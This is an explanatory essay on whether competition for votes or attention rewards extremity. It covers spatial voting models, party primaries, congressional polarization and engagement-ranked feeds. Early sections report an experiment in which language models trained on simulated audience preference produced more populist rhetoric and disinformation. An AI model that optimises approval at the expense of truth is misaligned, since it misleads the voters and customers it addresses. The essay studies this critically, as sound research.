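# Does competition for votes or attention reward extremity? The human evidence and what it implies for AI agents

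## What does it mean to say that competition rewards extremity?

A position is extreme here if it is far from the middle of the relevant population's views. Competition rewards extremity if competitors gain more votes or attention by taking more extreme positions. Candidates compete for votes, while writers, broadcasters, politicians and the platforms that carry them compete for attention. Political scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether such competition draws competitors toward the middle of public opinion or away from it, and researchers now ask a similar question about social media feeds.

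The question matters for AI because developers can train a language model on the same kind of reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, showed the results to simulated customers, voters and users, and then trained the models further on whichever version most of the audience preferred. A company that wants sales or a campaign that wants votes has an obvious motive to do the same with real people. Experiments on such systems are recent, so the nearest evidence available is the long record of which people won when they competed for votes and readers. That evidence may not transfer well to models, because much of human politics depends on things like party primaries and the supply of people willing to run for office, which have no obvious counterpart in the training of a model.

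### Positions, rhetoric and the audience's own views

People who complain that politics has become more extreme may have different changes in mind. Imagine a town where two candidates disagree about a bus subsidy. The median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side when all are ordered by position, wants to cut the subsidy by a tenth, and one candidate proposes exactly that. If she switches to abolishing the subsidy but stays courteous and persuades nobody, only her position has become more extreme. If she instead keeps the ten per cent cut but starts calling her opponents thieves, her rhetoric becomes hostile while her policy stays as moderate as before. If she gives the same mild speech all year and by the end her supporters want the subsidy abolished, only the audience's views have become more extreme.

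These changes often occur together, but evidence of one is not evidence of another. For example, El and Zou scored their models' campaign statements for populist rhetoric and disinformation but not for policy positions, so their election experiment provides evidence about changes in rhetoric but not in position.

Polarization in the audience can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarization is a growing distance between groups' policy positions. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, which surveys often measure as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. The supporters of two parties can hold the same views on taxes as they did a decade ago and still like each other less. Politicians can also move apart while most of the public stays where it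 was. And the average Democrat and the average Republican can move apart without anyone changing their mind, if conservatives leave the Democratic Party and liberals leave the Republican Party.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured these things side by side in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected posts from the Twitter feeds of 806 users and asked each user about every post that user considered political. Users rated the post's political leaning from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and the distance from zero served as the measure of partisanship. Users also reported whether the post's author was expressing animosity toward a political out-group, and whether reading the post made them feel better or worse about their own side and about the other side.

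The answers correspond only roughly to position, rhetoric and audience. A reader may well mark an angry post as "far left" because it is angry, in which case the partisanship score partly measures rhetoric. A feeling that someone reports seconds after reading a tweet is also very different from a settled change of attitude, and Milli and colleagues warn that the shifts they recorded may not last.

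### Adaptation, selection and amplification

If positions have become more extreme, in a legislature or in what people see on a screen, this could have happened in several ways. Competitors may have changed their positions to win votes or attention (adaptation). They may have kept their positions while the more extreme among them won more often (selection). Or a ranking may have shown the more extreme ones to more people than some baseline would (amplification), which can happen even if nobody changes position or wins office.

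Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested whether elections work through adaptation or selection. Under adaptation, voters affect policy because politicians move toward the centre to win votes (the median voter result, in its simplest form). Under selection, politicians cannot credibly promise to moderate, so voters merely elect one of the positions on offer. Evidence from the US House of Representatives favoured selection. A legislator's voting did not depend on how strong the party was in the district. For example, a large outside boost to the Democrats did not shift both parties' nominees to the left, as would be expected if both were chasing votes. If that is right, competition for House seats affects policy mostly by determining who is elected, and whether it rewards extremity depends on whether extreme candidates beat moderate ones.

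Training a language model blurs the line between selection and adaptation. In the simpler of El and Zou's two methods, the model writes competing messages, the audience picks a winner, and the researchers discard the loser and train the model to produce more text like the winner. Selection among messages therefore causes the model to adapt. A model also has no voting record, so the credibility problem that seems to keep politicians from changing their positions may constrain it much less.

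Amplification has to be measured against a baseline. The usual one is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers compare it with an engagement-ranked feed, which orders posts by how strongly the user is likely to react. Engagement means any recorded reaction, including clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking in April 2023 was based on predictions of ten types of engagement, including replying, reposting, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. They compared the first ten posts that each user's ranked feed would have shown with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. If the ranked posts are angrier, the user's choice of whom to follow cannot fully explain the difference.

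However, the ranking also affects the chronological baseline. Over months, people follow accounts that the ranked feed showed them. Authors learn what the ranking favours and write more of it, so amplification produces adaptation. Both processes bring material favoured by the ranking into the chronological feed, so comparing the feeds at one moment can miss part of the ranking's effect.

### Who judges, and how their reactions count

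The phrase "what the audience rewards" leaves out how responses are counted, which can determine the winner. Suppose a hundred people read two posts, one measured and one fierce, and 70 prefer the measured one.

| Who judges, and how | Measured post | Fierce post |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 readers, one vote each | 70 | 30 |
| The 40 members of one party, one vote each | 15 | 25 |
| A count of every reaction | 10 | 40 |

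In the second row, most of the people who like the fierce post belong to the same party. In the third, ten admirers of the measured post each press "like" once, while ten admirers of the fierce post each like it, share it, reply to it and come back to argue. Each person's preferences are the same in all three rows. The first row resembles a general election, the second a party primary, and the third an engagement-ranked feed, where the keenest people are counted many times.

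Counting reactions favours posts that people feel strongly about, whether or not those posts are extreme. If the readers with the strongest feelings were moderates, the same count would favour the centre. Hostile reactions count too, and a furious reply may raise a post's rank as much as a friendly one. So the counting rule alone does not show that attention rewards extremity, which also requires evidence about who reacts and to what.

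The same caution applies to experiments on AI. El and Zou describe one of their tasks as social media and its reward as engagement, but they used the same procedure as for elections. Each of 20 simulated users chose between two posts, and the majority's choice became the training example. This is closer to a small election than to a feed, because each simulated user had only one vote.

We also have to decide whether to believe what people do or what they say. Revealed preference is what someone's behaviour implies she wants, and stated preference is what she reports when asked. A ranking based on engagement relies on revealed preference, since it treats a reaction as a sign that the user wanted the post. Milli and colleagues measured stated preference by asking, for each post, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it, and scoring the answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no.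 The two preferences differed for political posts. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, yet the participants rated the political posts in that feed lower than those in the chronological one.

Neither the survey answer nor the behaviour is a sure guide to what people prefer, since people linger over things by reflex and give surveys answers that flatter them. The choice of measure matters for an AI agent because "audience approval" can refer to votes, choices between pairs, ratings or engagement, and an agent trained on ratings has a different target from one trained on replies.

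### Placing politicians on a scale

To test whether extreme candidates do better, researchers must first decide who is extreme. For members of the US Congress, the standard method uses roll-call votes, the recorded yeas and nays. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal invented an algorithm for this called NOMINATE. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) explains it for readers without advanced mathematics. Each legislator has an ideal point, the position on a line that she likes best. She is more likely to vote yea on a bill the closer the "yea" outcome is to her ideal point compared with the "nay" outcome, with some room for error. The algorithm searches for the positions of legislators and bills that make the actual voting record most probable.

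Everson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a legislature of three people and two votes. They move the legislators and the outcomes along a line by hand until each legislator is reasonably close to the outcomes she voted for. Legislators A, B and C end up near −1, 0 and +1 on a scale from most liberal to most conservative. With 435 House members and hundreds of votes a session, this requires an algorithm. Voteview publishes the resulting scores on its *Member Ideology* page. Most users take the first dimension, which scholars often interpret as economic liberalism and conservatism. Because the scores come from legislators' votes alone, they show how far a member is from her colleagues. Estimating how far she is from the public requires other evidence as well.

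Candidates who have never sat in Congress have no roll-call record there, which makes it hard to compare winners with losers. In *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace*, Bonica (2014) instead used more than 100 million campaign contribution records to estimate candidates' ideology from who gave them money. Because many donors give to politicians at several levels of government, the method can put governors, state legislators and members of Congress on a common scale.

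Donation scores and voting scores agree well on which party a politician belongs to, but much less on who is extreme within a party. Henry Waxman, a House Democrat, had one of the more liberal voting records in his party, but his donation score placed him in its more conservative half in several Congresses. This is a real weakness for studies of primaries, which have to compare candidates within the same party.

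### The close-primary comparison

Once the candidates have scores, it is tempting to compare how extreme and moderate nominees fare in general elections. But parties nominate extremists in different sorts of districts from those where they nominate moderates, so a raw comparison mixes the candidate with the place. Researchers therefore look at primaries that an extremist barely won or barely lost. Whether she gets 50.5 per cent or 49.5 is close to a matter of luck, and districts on either side of the line should be alike on average. A difference in how the party then does in the general election can be put down to the nominee. This is a regression discontinuity design, and in its basic form researchers estimate

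*party's vote share = a + b × E + f(m) + error*

where *E* is 1 if the extremist won the primary and 0 if she lost, *m* is her margin, and *f* is a smooth curve that absorbs whatever changes gradually with the margin. The number of interest is *b*, the sudden jump at a margin of zero. If *b* is negative, there is an extremist penalty: the party has lost votes by running the more extreme of the two candidates it could have had.

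Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, counts more than a hundred published articles that use close elections to compare types of politician. He objects that luck balances the districts but not the candidates. If primary voters favour the more extreme candidate, as they appear to in House races, then a moderate who nearly ties with a more extreme opponent probably has some other strength, perhaps a better campaign or a better-known name. That strength may explain part of her advantage in the general election. Defenders of the design reply that a party always nominates a whole person, so it needs to know the effect of nominating that kind of person. That seems a fair answer for parties. But an AI system can vary its stated position while holding the rest of the message fixed, so predicting its behaviour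 requires knowing the effect of the position itself, and Marshall is right that a close election does not isolate that effect.

Chance can also fail to balance the districts when there are too few of them. In *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'*, Hall and Thompson (2025) corrected their earlier study of House primaries from 2006 to 2014 after the political scientist Adam Bonica alerted them to a problem. By chance, the party's previous presidential vote was about 6 to 12 percentage points lower in districts where the extremist had barely won the primary than in districts where the moderate had. That gap was about as large as the penalty the study had reported. One of the comparisons rested on only 113 primaries. Hall and Thompson still think the method is sound when it draws on many years of elections, but they call it fragile, and for many questions they now prefer designs that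 follow many more races over time.

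## When should competition for votes pull candidates to the centre, and when apart?

Studies that measure an extremist penalty test an old theory that two candidates who want the same voters end up taking the same position. The idea came from an economics paper, *Stability in Competition*, in which Hotelling (1929) imagined two shops on one street. Customers are spread evenly along the street and pay to carry their goods home. A shop that moves toward its rival keeps the customers behind it and gains some of those in between, so the two shops end up almost side by side.

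Hotelling thought this wasteful, because customers would travel least if each shop stood a quarter of the way in from opposite ends. He saw the same "excessive sameness" in cider, furniture, Methodist and Presbyterian churches, and American political parties. The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs, and he observed that they could move toward the Republican position without fear of losing committed free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans.

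### Why two candidates meet at the median

*Spatial models of political competition under plurality rule* (Osborne, 1995) sets out the argument's assumptions. Policy varies along a single line. Exactly two candidates compete, they care only about winning, and they know where the voters are. Everyone votes and chooses the nearer candidate.

Suppose one candidate stands at the median voter's position, *m*, and the other stands somewhere to the right. Voters at *m* or to its left, who make up at least half the electorate, are nearer to the first candidate. So are voters just to the right of *m*, which gives her a majority. The same reasoning applies if her rival stands to the left. A candidate who stands anywhere else therefore loses to an opponent at *m*, and the only arrangement that neither wants to leave is both standing at *m*.

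If 100 voters are split evenly among the positions 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10, the median is 5. A candidate at 5 beats one at 8 by 60 to 40, because he wins every voter below the halfway point of 6.5. The candidate at 8 would still lose 60 to 40 if he moved to 6, and could tie only by moving to 5. The 40 voters at the two ends give neither candidate an extra reason to move towards them, because they have nobody better to vote for.

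The Scottish economist Duncan Black had proved the underlying theorem for committees in 1948. *Duncan Black* (Aldrich, 2023) explains that he assumed members have single-peaked preferences: each has one favourite, and likes the alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Anyone may propose anything, and members vote on two proposals at a time. The median member's favourite then defeats every other proposal. Black did not explain why anyone would propose it. *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which he takes the motions as given and declines to ask where they come from.

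Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumes that parties are teams of people who want the income, prestige and power of office, and who "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes". This gives both parties a reason to adopt the position Black had identified, which no other can beat.

Downs expected real politics to fit this result less neatly, because people with money or knowledge can sway poorly informed voters, and a government that wants to win will give those people extra attention. But the basic result is fairly robust. Osborne notes that it still holds if the candidates choose their positions one after the other instead of simultaneously. It also extends to a legislature. If two parties must each take one national position and each wants a majority of seats, both adopt the median of the district medians.

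### When some voters stay at home

Hotelling noticed that his argument is weaker if distant customers buy less when the goods cost them more. A shop that moves toward its rival then sells less to the customers behind it, so the two shops will stay some distance apart. The political equivalent is abstention from alienation, where people do not vote if no candidate is close enough to their views.

Suppose the 100 voters stay home whenever the nearest candidate is more than 4 away. With both candidates at 5, the voters at 0 and 10 abstain, and each candidate gets 30 of the remaining 60 votes. If one candidate moves to 4, the group at 0 votes too, and she gets 40 votes from the groups at 0 and 3. Her opponent also gets 40, because he no longer shares the groups at 5 and 7. If he then moves to 6, the group at 10 votes as well, and both candidates get 50.

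Whether this gives the candidates a reason to diverge depends on what they want. Each move brought the mover ten more votes, but the election was tied throughout, and no position on the line beats an opponent at 5. Candidates who care only about winning could stay where they were, while those who want as many votes as possible would spread out. People who compete for attention are more like the second group, since a columnist gains from a larger readership even if a rival's grows just as fast.

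For competition to pull candidates apart, there must also be enough voters at the ends. With only 5 voters at each of 0 and 10, and 30 at each of the three middle positions, a candidate who moves from 5 to 4 drops from 45 votes to 35, while her opponent rises to 60.

People may also abstain out of indifference, when the candidates are so alike that choosing between them is not worth the trip. Osborne describes a model by the economist John Ledyard in which voters weigh the effort of voting against the chance of changing the result. The two candidates still converge, though not necessarily on the median. When they differ slightly, the people who vote are those who care most about the difference, so the candidates' positions depend on how strongly voters feel as well as how many are on each side. If a voter's loss grows with the square of her distance from the policy, the candidates meet at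 the mean of the voters' positions. In the 100-voter example the mean is also 5. If the group at 10 moved out to 20, the median would stay at 5, but the mean would rise to 7 and both candidates would move there.

Osborne is uneasy about the assumption behind this, which implies that extremists are more sensitive than anyone else to small differences between moderates. If extremists instead see little difference between moderates, they are the ones who abstain. Ledyard's model also has the awkward implication that nobody votes once the candidates are identical.

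### Parties that care about policy

Downs's politicians would adopt any policy that won. Two parties that care only about which policy the winner enacts still converge if they know the median voter's position and their own ideals lie on opposite sides of it. A party that holds out for something closer to its ideal loses and gets its opponent's policy.

Uncertainty changes this. Let the left party's ideal be 0 and the right party's 10, and let each lose one unit of satisfaction for every unit that policy lies from its ideal. The parties know only that the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6. If the left party stands at *x* and the right party at *y*, the left wins when the median falls below the midpoint between them, so its chance of winning is

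*P = ((x + y)/2 − 4) / 2*

Winning moves policy from *y* to *x*. The left party's expected gain from competing is therefore

*P × (y − x) = (x + y − 8)(y − x) / 4*

The slope of this expression with respect to *x* is (8 − 2*x*)/4, which is zero at *x* = 4 whatever the right party does. The same calculation for the right party gives *y* = 6. At 4 and 6, each party wins half the time, and the expected policy is 5. If the left party moved to 5, it would win three-quarters of the time, but the expected policy would be 5.25, which it likes less.

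The parties would not stay together at 5 either. The left could move back to 4 and still win one time in four. When it lost, it would be no worse off, because its opponent would enact 5 anyway.

The gap between the platforms equals the width of the uncertainty, which is 2 in this example. If better polling narrowed the range to between 4.5 and 5.5, the platforms would be 4.5 and 5.5. The gap also narrows if the parties value holding office. If winning is worth *b* units of policy to each party, the platforms become 4 + *b*/2 and 6 − *b*/2, and they meet at 5 once *b* reaches 2. Osborne credits Donald Wittman with an early proof, in 1983, that candidates take different positions when they care about policy and are unsure what voters want. He also cites Randall Calvert's 1985 result that the outcome changes smoothly as candidates care more about office. Small departures from Downs's assumptions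 therefore produce only small gaps, and a large gap requires great uncertainty or some other cause.

That other cause may be a lack of trust. The calculation assumes that the winner does what she promised. Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that if nothing binds her to her promises, voters will ignore the platforms and expect each party to enact its ideal policy. Parties with ideals at 0 and 10 then do not converge. Repeated elections can give parties some reason to keep their promises, since voters may later punish a party that breaks its word. The House evidence from Lee, Moretti and Butler looks more like the case in which promises do not bind.

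### A third candidate, and more

A newcomer can easily beat two candidates who both stand at the median. If all 100 voters vote, a newcomer at 6 wins the 40 voters at 7 and 10, while the two candidates at 5 get 30 each.

Thomas Palfrey worked out in 1984 what two established parties would do if they expected a third to enter. In Osborne's version, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the established parties move first, and every party wants as many votes as it can get. The established parties stand at 1/4 and 3/4, where Hotelling thought the shops ought to be. The entrant stands at 1/2 and gets 25 per cent of the vote, while the others get 37.5 per cent each. If the left party moved in to 0.3, the entrant would stand just to its left and take nearly 30 per cent, and the left party's share would fall to 22.5 per cent.

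The separation between the established parties depends on an entrant who is willing to run and lose. Osborne finds that it can disappear if candidates care only about winning and may stay out of the race. In one equilibrium, the newcomer and one established party both take the median position, while the other established party does not run.

With three candidates already in the race, positions may never settle. Candidates at 4, 5 and 6 get 40, 20 and 40 votes. The middle candidate can double her vote by moving to 7, which leaves the candidate at 6 with 10 votes and a reason to move too. Osborne shows that if three or more candidates would rather stay out than lose, almost no distribution of voters allows a stable set of positions. Gary Cox did find stable positions under other assumptions, with evenly spread voters and candidates who each want the largest possible margin.

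Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most votes wins, a vote for anyone but the two leaders is very unlikely to affect the result. Supporters of a candidate who is running third therefore do better to choose between those two, and they often do. The race is then between two candidates again, and both are drawn back towards the centre.

Proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, weakens that pressure. If there is one party at each of the five groups in the example, each gets 20 votes and a fifth of the seats. The party at 10 gains nothing by moving to 8, because the voters at 7 already have a party at 7. In a single-winner election, 20 votes out of 100 would usually win nothing. Parties can therefore survive far from the centre under proportional rules, although the resulting policy also depends on which of them form a coalition.

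### Popularity, and more than one issue

Candidates differ in competence, honesty and fame as well as in policy. Suppose voters choose the better-liked candidate unless her opponent is more than 1 unit closer to them. If both stand at 5, she wins all 100 votes. Her opponent does better at 7, where he still loses but wins the 40 voters at 7 and 10.

Her popularity also lets her stand at 6 without being beaten, because the voters at 5 are only 1 unit away from her and no opponent can be more than 1 unit closer to them. A popular candidate with strong views can therefore act on some of them.

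Being well known can have a similar effect. Osborne considers voters who dislike risk and are less sure where one of the candidates stands. Suppose voters' loss grows with the square of the distance between their own position and the policy. An incumbent is known to stand at exactly 5, while voters think the challenger's true position varies around his announced one with a standard deviation of 2. If the challenger also announces 5, he gets no votes, because he offers the same expected policy with more risk. At 6 he gets the 20 voters at 10. His best choice on that side is 7, where he also splits the group at 7 with the incumbent and gets 30 votes in total.

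Adding a second issue creates a more fundamental problem, because there is then usually no median position. Suppose three voters' ideal combinations of tax and immigration policy, each on a numerical scale, are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 9). A platform at (5, 3) loses to one at (5, 0), which is nearer to the first two voters. That platform loses to (3, 3), which is nearer to the first and third. But (3, 3) loses to the original platform, (5, 3), which is nearer to the second and third. Whatever one candidate proposes, another can find a platform that two of the three voters prefer.

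Aldrich traces this problem to Black himself, who found with R. A. Newing in 1951 that a stable majority choice in two dimensions requires very unusual preferences. Richard McKelvey, Norman Schofield and others later worked out the general conditions.

Candidates can stay near the centre even when no platform is a stable winner. Osborne reports a result by McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook that candidates who choose their platforms partly at random can reach an equilibrium in which they stay within a central region. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no proposal can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. The three voters above do not meet those conditions, since their mean, (5, 3), loses by two votes to one. For larger and more evenly spread electorates, though, the result suggests that the middle keeps much of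 its advantage even when it can lose a simple majority vote.

### Primaries and mutual extremism

An American candidate usually has to win a party primary before the general election. Primary voters have their own median position, and a candidate who leaves it for the centre risks losing the nomination. Theorists disagree about whether this risk is enough to keep the parties apart. *Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch, 2026) cites a model by Gilles Serra in which primaries make no difference and candidates still converge, and a laboratory experiment by Jonathan Woon in which primaries did produce divergence. Welch argues that primaries do most to sustain extremism when the electorate is polarized and people do not turn out for candidates far from their own views.

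In his main example, voters occupy seven positions from −3 to +3. Two Democrats and two Republicans each choose a position and must keep it through both the primary and the general election. Each voter joins the primary of whichever party has the candidate nearest to her. Turnout falls with distance: everyone at a candidate's own position votes, but only 75 per cent of her supporters one step away do so and 56 per cent of those two steps away. The number of voters at position *k* is proportional to

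*100(1 − α) + 10α|k|*

At α = 0, voters are spread evenly. As α rises, the centre empties and the distribution of voters forms two peaks, until at α = 1 there are no voters at the centre, position 0.

When α is 0.85, with both Democrats at −2 and both Republicans at +2, the general election is a tie and each of the four has a one in four chance of taking office. A Democrat who moved in to −1 would win the general election by about 81.5 votes to 80.0, allowing for turnout, but she would lose the primary. The other Democrat, still at −2, would keep the large groups of voters at −3 and −2 and win the primary with 64 per cent. A Democrat who moved out to −3 would also lose the primary. Welch calls this the primary trap. Both Democrats would gain if they moved to −1 together, but either one who moved there alone would lose the primary.

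The trap matters only while the nominee has some chance in the general election. If the Republicans stood at +1 instead of +2, a Democrat at −2 would lose 80.0 to 81.5, so winning the primary from there would be worthless. As Welch argues, an extreme party can stay competitive only against another extreme party.

The same voters can also support more than one stable arrangement of candidates. For any α between 0 and about 0.80, three are stable: all four candidates at 0, the parties at −1 and +1, or the parties at −2 and +2. The first stops being stable at 0.80 and the second at 0.87. Parties at −3 and +3 become stable only at 0.98, when the centre is almost empty. If voters are spread evenly or concentrated in the middle, even the arrangement at −2 and +2 is unstable. Welch does not explain which stable arrangement a country would end up with, but suggests that history or coordination among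 party leaders might decide it.

Welch describes candidates in these equilibria as far more extreme than the voters, but that needs some qualification. In the seven-position version, a candidate at +2 is well away from the centre of the whole electorate but no further out than the average voter on her own side. With 1,001 positions the range widens, and at α = 0.6 he finds stable arrangements all the way from the centre to the far ends.

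Welch claims that a slight moderation of one side's voters can end extremism on both sides. He starts with α = 0.90 on each side, where parties at −2 and +2 are the only stable arrangement, and lowers it to 0.89 on the right alone. A Republican at +2 now beats a Democrat at −2 by about 75 votes to 73. Because the model contains no chance events, even this narrow lead means the Democrats always lose. New arrangements become stable. In one, all four candidates stand at +1. In another, the Republicans stay at +2 while both Democrats stand at +1, on the Republican side of the centre, and win by 62 to 57. Welch calls this "moderation export". The reverse can also happen: a small rise in polarization on the more moderate side can push both parties away from the centre.

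This part of the argument is very doubtful because lowering α on the right adds voters there as well as making them more moderate. Under Welch's formula, the right half of the electorate grows from 84 to 86.4 while the left half stays at 84. Scaling the right half back to 84 makes candidates at −2 and +2 tie exactly as before. The Republican lead in this example therefore comes entirely from the extra voters, not from greater moderation on the right.

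Even with the extra voters, it is unclear how the Democrats would get to +1. Welch's appendix shows that no single Democrat can gain by leaving −2, because a candidate who moves inward still loses the primary. The old positions can therefore persist, with the Democrats losing every election. Welch accepts that the Democrats cannot get out of this position if primaries are closed to the other side's voters, or if voters are loyal enough to their own party. If the outcome of a 75-to-73 race were at all uncertain, the Democrats' chances would presumably fall a little instead of vanishing, which would make the collapse less sudden. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Small Shift in Voter Composition in Primaries Could Push the US* presents the finding as a shift of 1 per cent in who votes in a primary, but the quantity that changes by 0.01 is α, which describes the shape of one side's electorate.

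The primary trap does not depend on the collapse, and it is the more useful part of the model. It also suggests that a candidate with enough personal appeal might escape. In the most polarized case, with α = 1 and everyone at −3 or +3, a Democrat can move to −2 and still win the primary if her appeal brings her more than 9.1 per cent more votes than her position alone would. How often real primaries work like this, and how large any later penalty for extreme nominees is, are empirical questions.

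### Conditions and the direction in which each pushes

| Condition | Direction | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates who want only to win, one issue, full turnout | Together, at the median | Candidates know where the voters are |
| Voters abstain when both candidates are too distant | Apart | Many voters near the ends, and candidates who value extra votes as well as victory |
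| Voters abstain when the candidates are too alike | Together, but perhaps away from the median | How strongly distant voters feel about small differences |
| Policy-minded parties, median known | Together | Party ideals on opposite sides of the median, and binding promises |
| Policy-minded parties, median uncertain | Apart | The width of the uncertainty, less the value of office |
| Winners free to break their promises | Apart | Whether later elections punish them |
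| Threat of a third entrant | Apart | An entrant who will run even if she expects to lose |
| Three or more candidates under plurality rule | Often no stable positions | Whether voters desert the trailing candidates, which restores the pull to the centre |
| Proportional representation | Apart | Enough voters near the ends to win seats |
| One candidate more popular or better known | Apart | The size of the advantage, and whether the stronger candidate wants to use it for policy |
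| Several issues at once | No stable position, though often still central | How evenly the voters are spread |
| Party primaries | Apart | A two-humped electorate, low turnout for distant candidates, and an opposing party that is also extreme |

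## How far have parties moved apart, and is competition the cause?

The Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress have moved far apart since the 1970s. Researchers usually measure the gap by subtracting the average Democratic NOMINATE score from the average Republican one, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) calculates this gap for every Congress since 1879. In the table below, the House averages for the first two Congresses come from Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022), and those for the latest come from *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* (2026), a data-analysis course's worked example that uses the same Voteview scores.

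| Congress | House Democrats | House Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2021–22 | −0.38 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 2025–26 | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans had less conservative records than the most conservative Democrat. That overlap disappeared after the 2002 elections. The Senate has changed in a similar way, and Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) put the gap between the parties there at more than 0.9.

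The parties were much closer together for the first three decades after the Second World War. Brookings' *Vital Statistics* (2017) uses an older version of the House scores, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table. On that scale the gap was 0.40 in 1947, 0.49 in 1977 and 1.08 in 2015. Republicans moved slightly towards the centre before 1977.

The Democrats' change happened almost entirely in the South. According to Pew Research Center, Southerners made up nearly a third of House Democrats in 1971–72 and averaged −0.144, while Democrats from elsewhere averaged −0.388. Fifty years later the two groups averaged −0.383 and −0.381, so Democrats outside the South had not moved left on this measure. The party's average fell because Republicans and more liberal Democrats replaced conservative Southern Democrats. Republicans moved right everywhere, reaching 0.57 in the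 South and 0.46 in the rest of the country.

### What roll-call scores leave out

NOMINATE scores record who votes with whom and take no account of how drastic the bills are. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* gives the example of a bill to cut the income tax rate by one per cent, with every Republican voting for it and every Democrat against. If the bill had abolished the income tax and the vote had split the same way, the scores would be identical. Comparing scores across decades is therefore risky, since members in 1975 and 2025 voted on different bills.

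Party leaders also choose much of what comes to a vote. Saunders (2026), in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes*, points out that leaders avoid votes on trade, immigration and war powers, which could split their own members. In 2025, a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 85.3 per cent of roll calls, above the previous record of 74.6 per cent in 2023. But Roll Call, which published these figures in *Vote studies* (2026), warns that the Senate now inflates the count by voting twice on many nominees, first to end debate and then to confirm.

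McCarty's *In defense of DW-NOMINATE* (2016) accepts many such criticisms but argues that their practical importance is often overstated. One way to check is to ask politicians the same questions year after year. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder's *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (2022) does this with the answers of 698 House candidates who responded at least twice to questionnaires that Project Vote Smart sent out between 1996 and 2008.

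The parties did move apart on these fixed questions, so the trend is not just a product of the agenda. But the gap grew mainly on social issues, with little sign of growth on economics or foreign policy. Individual legislators hardly changed their answers. Nearly all the growth came from more extreme newcomers replacing moderates, mostly on the Republican side. In NOMINATE scores, by contrast, about half the growth comes from sitting members changing how they vote. The questionnaire sample is self-selected and covers only about 28 per cent of the members who served in those years. However, the parties' voting records diverged by almost the same amount in this sample as in the whole House.

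### Sorting among voters

Among voters, some of the gap may come from partisan sorting, in which people move to the party that fits the views they already hold. Imagine 100 people on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), with 30 at 2, 40 at 5 and 30 at 8. At first, each party contains all three groups. Then the ten conservative Democrats and the ten liberal Republicans swap parties. Later, the moderates leave both parties and call themselves independents.

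| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 at 2, 20 at 5, 10 at 8 | 10 at 2, 20 at 5, 20 at 8 | 1.2 |
| After the swap | 30 at 2, 20 at 5 | 20 at 5, 30 at 8 | 3.6 |
| After the moderates leave | 30 at 2 | 30 at 8 | 6.0 |

The gap is now five times as wide, though nobody has changed their opinion and the median voter is still at 5. Sorting can still change how candidates behave. The swap alone moves the median Democrat from 5 to 2, so a candidate who must first win a Democratic primary has a new reason to move left.

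American voters have clearly sorted by ideology. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Democrats called themselves liberal in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 1994. The share of Republicans who called themselves conservative rose from 58 to 77 per cent. Only 27 per cent of adults now identify with each party. Nearly half of independents call themselves moderate, much as in the last row of the example.

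But sorting cannot be the whole explanation, because it would leave the national totals unchanged. Between 1992 and 2025, the share of all adults who called themselves liberal rose from 17 to 28 per cent, while the share who called themselves moderate fell from 43 to 33 per cent. Some people may have changed only their label, since "liberal" may not mean what it did in 1992. But surveys on particular issues also show real movement. The Bulwark cites an analysis which found that, over two decades, Democratic voters moved further left on immigration, abortion and guns than Republican voters moved right, and that voters in both parties moved left on same-sex marriage. In Congress, by contrast, Republicans moved further than Democrats.

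Many people still do not fit neatly into either party. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology and their party's* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 5,103 adults, in which only about a quarter of partisans placed themselves at exactly the same point as their party on an 11-point scale. Pew Research Center (2026) also grouped the public by political values and found four highly ideological groups, two on the left and two on the right. The two on the right make up 21 per cent of adults. To win, both parties also need votes from people who do not fully support either agenda.

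Political scientists disagree about whether politicians or voters moved first. Saunders describes a long argument with Morris Fiorina, who held that politicians polarized before voters sorted themselves into parties by ideology. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz held that voters were doing plenty of polarizing themselves. If Fiorina is right, politicians were not simply following their voters.

### Do close elections produce moderates?

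If competition for votes moderates politicians, those in a weak electoral position should vote more moderately than those in a strong one. Lee and colleagues tested this with the 915 House elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote. The winning party had the advantages of holding the seat at the next election, and its chance of winning again was 48 percentage points higher than if it had narrowly lost the first one.

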